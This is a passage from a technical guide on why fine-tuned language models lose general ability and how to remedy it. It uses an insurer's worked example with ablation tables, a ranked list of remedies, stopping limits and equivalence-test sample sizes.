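| Same run, first epoch | 4,000 | −2.4 | 7 |
| All synthetic data, one fifth of the learning rate | 4,000 | −1.2 | 2 |
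| Real data | 400 | +1.3 | 4 |
| Random synthetic data | 400 | −0.8 | 5 |
| Random synthetic data | 2,600 | −2.7 | 10 |
| Checked synthetic data | 2,600 | +2.3 | 10 |
| Checked data, known facts only | 1,800 | +1.9 | 9 |
| Checked data, rephrased | 2,600 | +2.8 | 4 |

About 13% of answers change between runs, so the standard error of a difference is roughly 1 point, and gaps of less than 2 points could be chance. Checking the answers made the target gain 5 points larger than with a random set of the same size. Also removing the true but unknown facts made no clear difference, so wrong answers are the more likely cause of the lower domain score.

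The loss in instruction following seems to come more from unfamiliar wording and large training steps than from false facts. It stayed at 10 points after the insurer removed the wrong answers, but fell to 4 when the starting model rephrased the answers. A lower learning rate reduced it to 2 points even with the original data. The insurer needs to correct its data and also use a lower learning rate.

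### Which remedy to try first

If the domain score fell, correcting wrong answers in the training data comes before everything else in the table below, because gentler training on false answers still teaches the model some of them. If only general scores fell, the developer can follow the table's order, which starts with the options that need the fewest resources and ends with those that require running a second model.

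| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt or retrieval with the starting model | Example questions or reliable documents | No training |
| Earlier checkpoint or averaged weights | Saved weights | Tests only |
| Lower learning rate and smaller batches | The same training data | About four runs |
| Masked or rephrased answers | The starting model | Minutes to prepare a small dataset |
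| Replay | Original data, or text written by the starting model | Longer training |
| On-policy training | A reward, or example answers and a capable model | Several times the training time |
| Starting model and specialist together | A specialist that is better in the domain | More memory or time for every answer |

The first row belongs at the top because a better prompt may make fine-tuning unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues argue that correct formats, better answer parsing, suitable sampling settings and a few examples in the prompt could have produced the gains in the papers they examined. Retrieval is usually better for facts that change often, such as the insurer's prices.

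Methods that change the answers differ widely in preparation time. For the two models that Wu and colleagues studied most closely, masking unlikely tokens took 5 to 8 minutes of GPU time per dataset, compared with 29 to 39 minutes for rephrasing and at least 12 hours for self-generated answers. Masking is unsuitable if the unlikely tokens are the facts the model needs to learn.

What the developer has available can change the order:

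- **A reliable reward.** If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning or repeatedly refreshed self-generated answers may be worth trying before replay. Both protected general ability well in earlier comparisons.
- **The original training data.** Replay becomes easier and can move up the list. Without those data, dialogues that the starting model writes itself are a reasonable substitute.
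- **Spare compute but no reward.** On-policy self-distillation is an option if the starting model does the task well when it sees an example answer.

General tests can be slow to run after every attempt. Between tests, the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting can help rank similar runs, because a developer can measure it during training without any old data.

### When to stop and keep the starting model

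The developer should set three limits before trying remedies: the smallest gain that would justify a release, the largest acceptable drop on each general test, and the maximum number of training runs. Without these limits, the developer can easily keep trying until one run looks good by chance. The search ends when a model meets both performance limits on questions not used before, or when no runs remain. It can also end early if two remedies aimed at the diagnosed cause bring no improvement larger than the noise.

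In all other cases, the developer keeps the starting model. This includes unclear results, because only a clear improvement justifies the extra cost and risk of the fine-tuned model.

A drop too small to reach significance doesn't prove that general ability survived. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about models compressed to save memory. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh's alternative is to choose a margin $m$ and require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it. If the models are truly equal and a share $p$ of answers changes, the test needs about

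$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}$$

questions to succeed 80% of the time. With 8% of answers changing, that is about 550 questions for a 3-point margin and 1,240 for a 2-point margin.

When a model is scored on several general benchmarks, the results also need to be combined into one decision. Kübler and colleagues offer a pooled test, which combines all the questions into one set, and a max-drop test, which checks whether the largest drop on any benchmark is too big to be chance. The max-drop test suits fine-tuning well because training can ruin instruction following while leaving multiple-choice scores almost unchanged.

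The insurer requires a gain of at least 3 points on the target task and a drop of less than 3 points in instruction following. It trains on the 2,600 checked pairs at the lower learning rate and leaves out rephrasing, which could introduce new errors. On the 600 unused questions, 68 answers change from wrong to right and 41 from right to wrong, a gain of 4.5 points ($z$ = 2.6). On 900 instruction-following prompts, the score falls by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from a rise of 0.3 to a fall of 2.8.

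The new model meets both limits, though the 95% interval for its target gain is wide, at 1.1 to 7.9 points. A paired test compares only two particular models, so the insurer repeats the training with another random seed to check whether the same settings work again. The second run gives a similar result, so the insurer releases the new model to a small share of customers and keeps the starting model ready to replace it.
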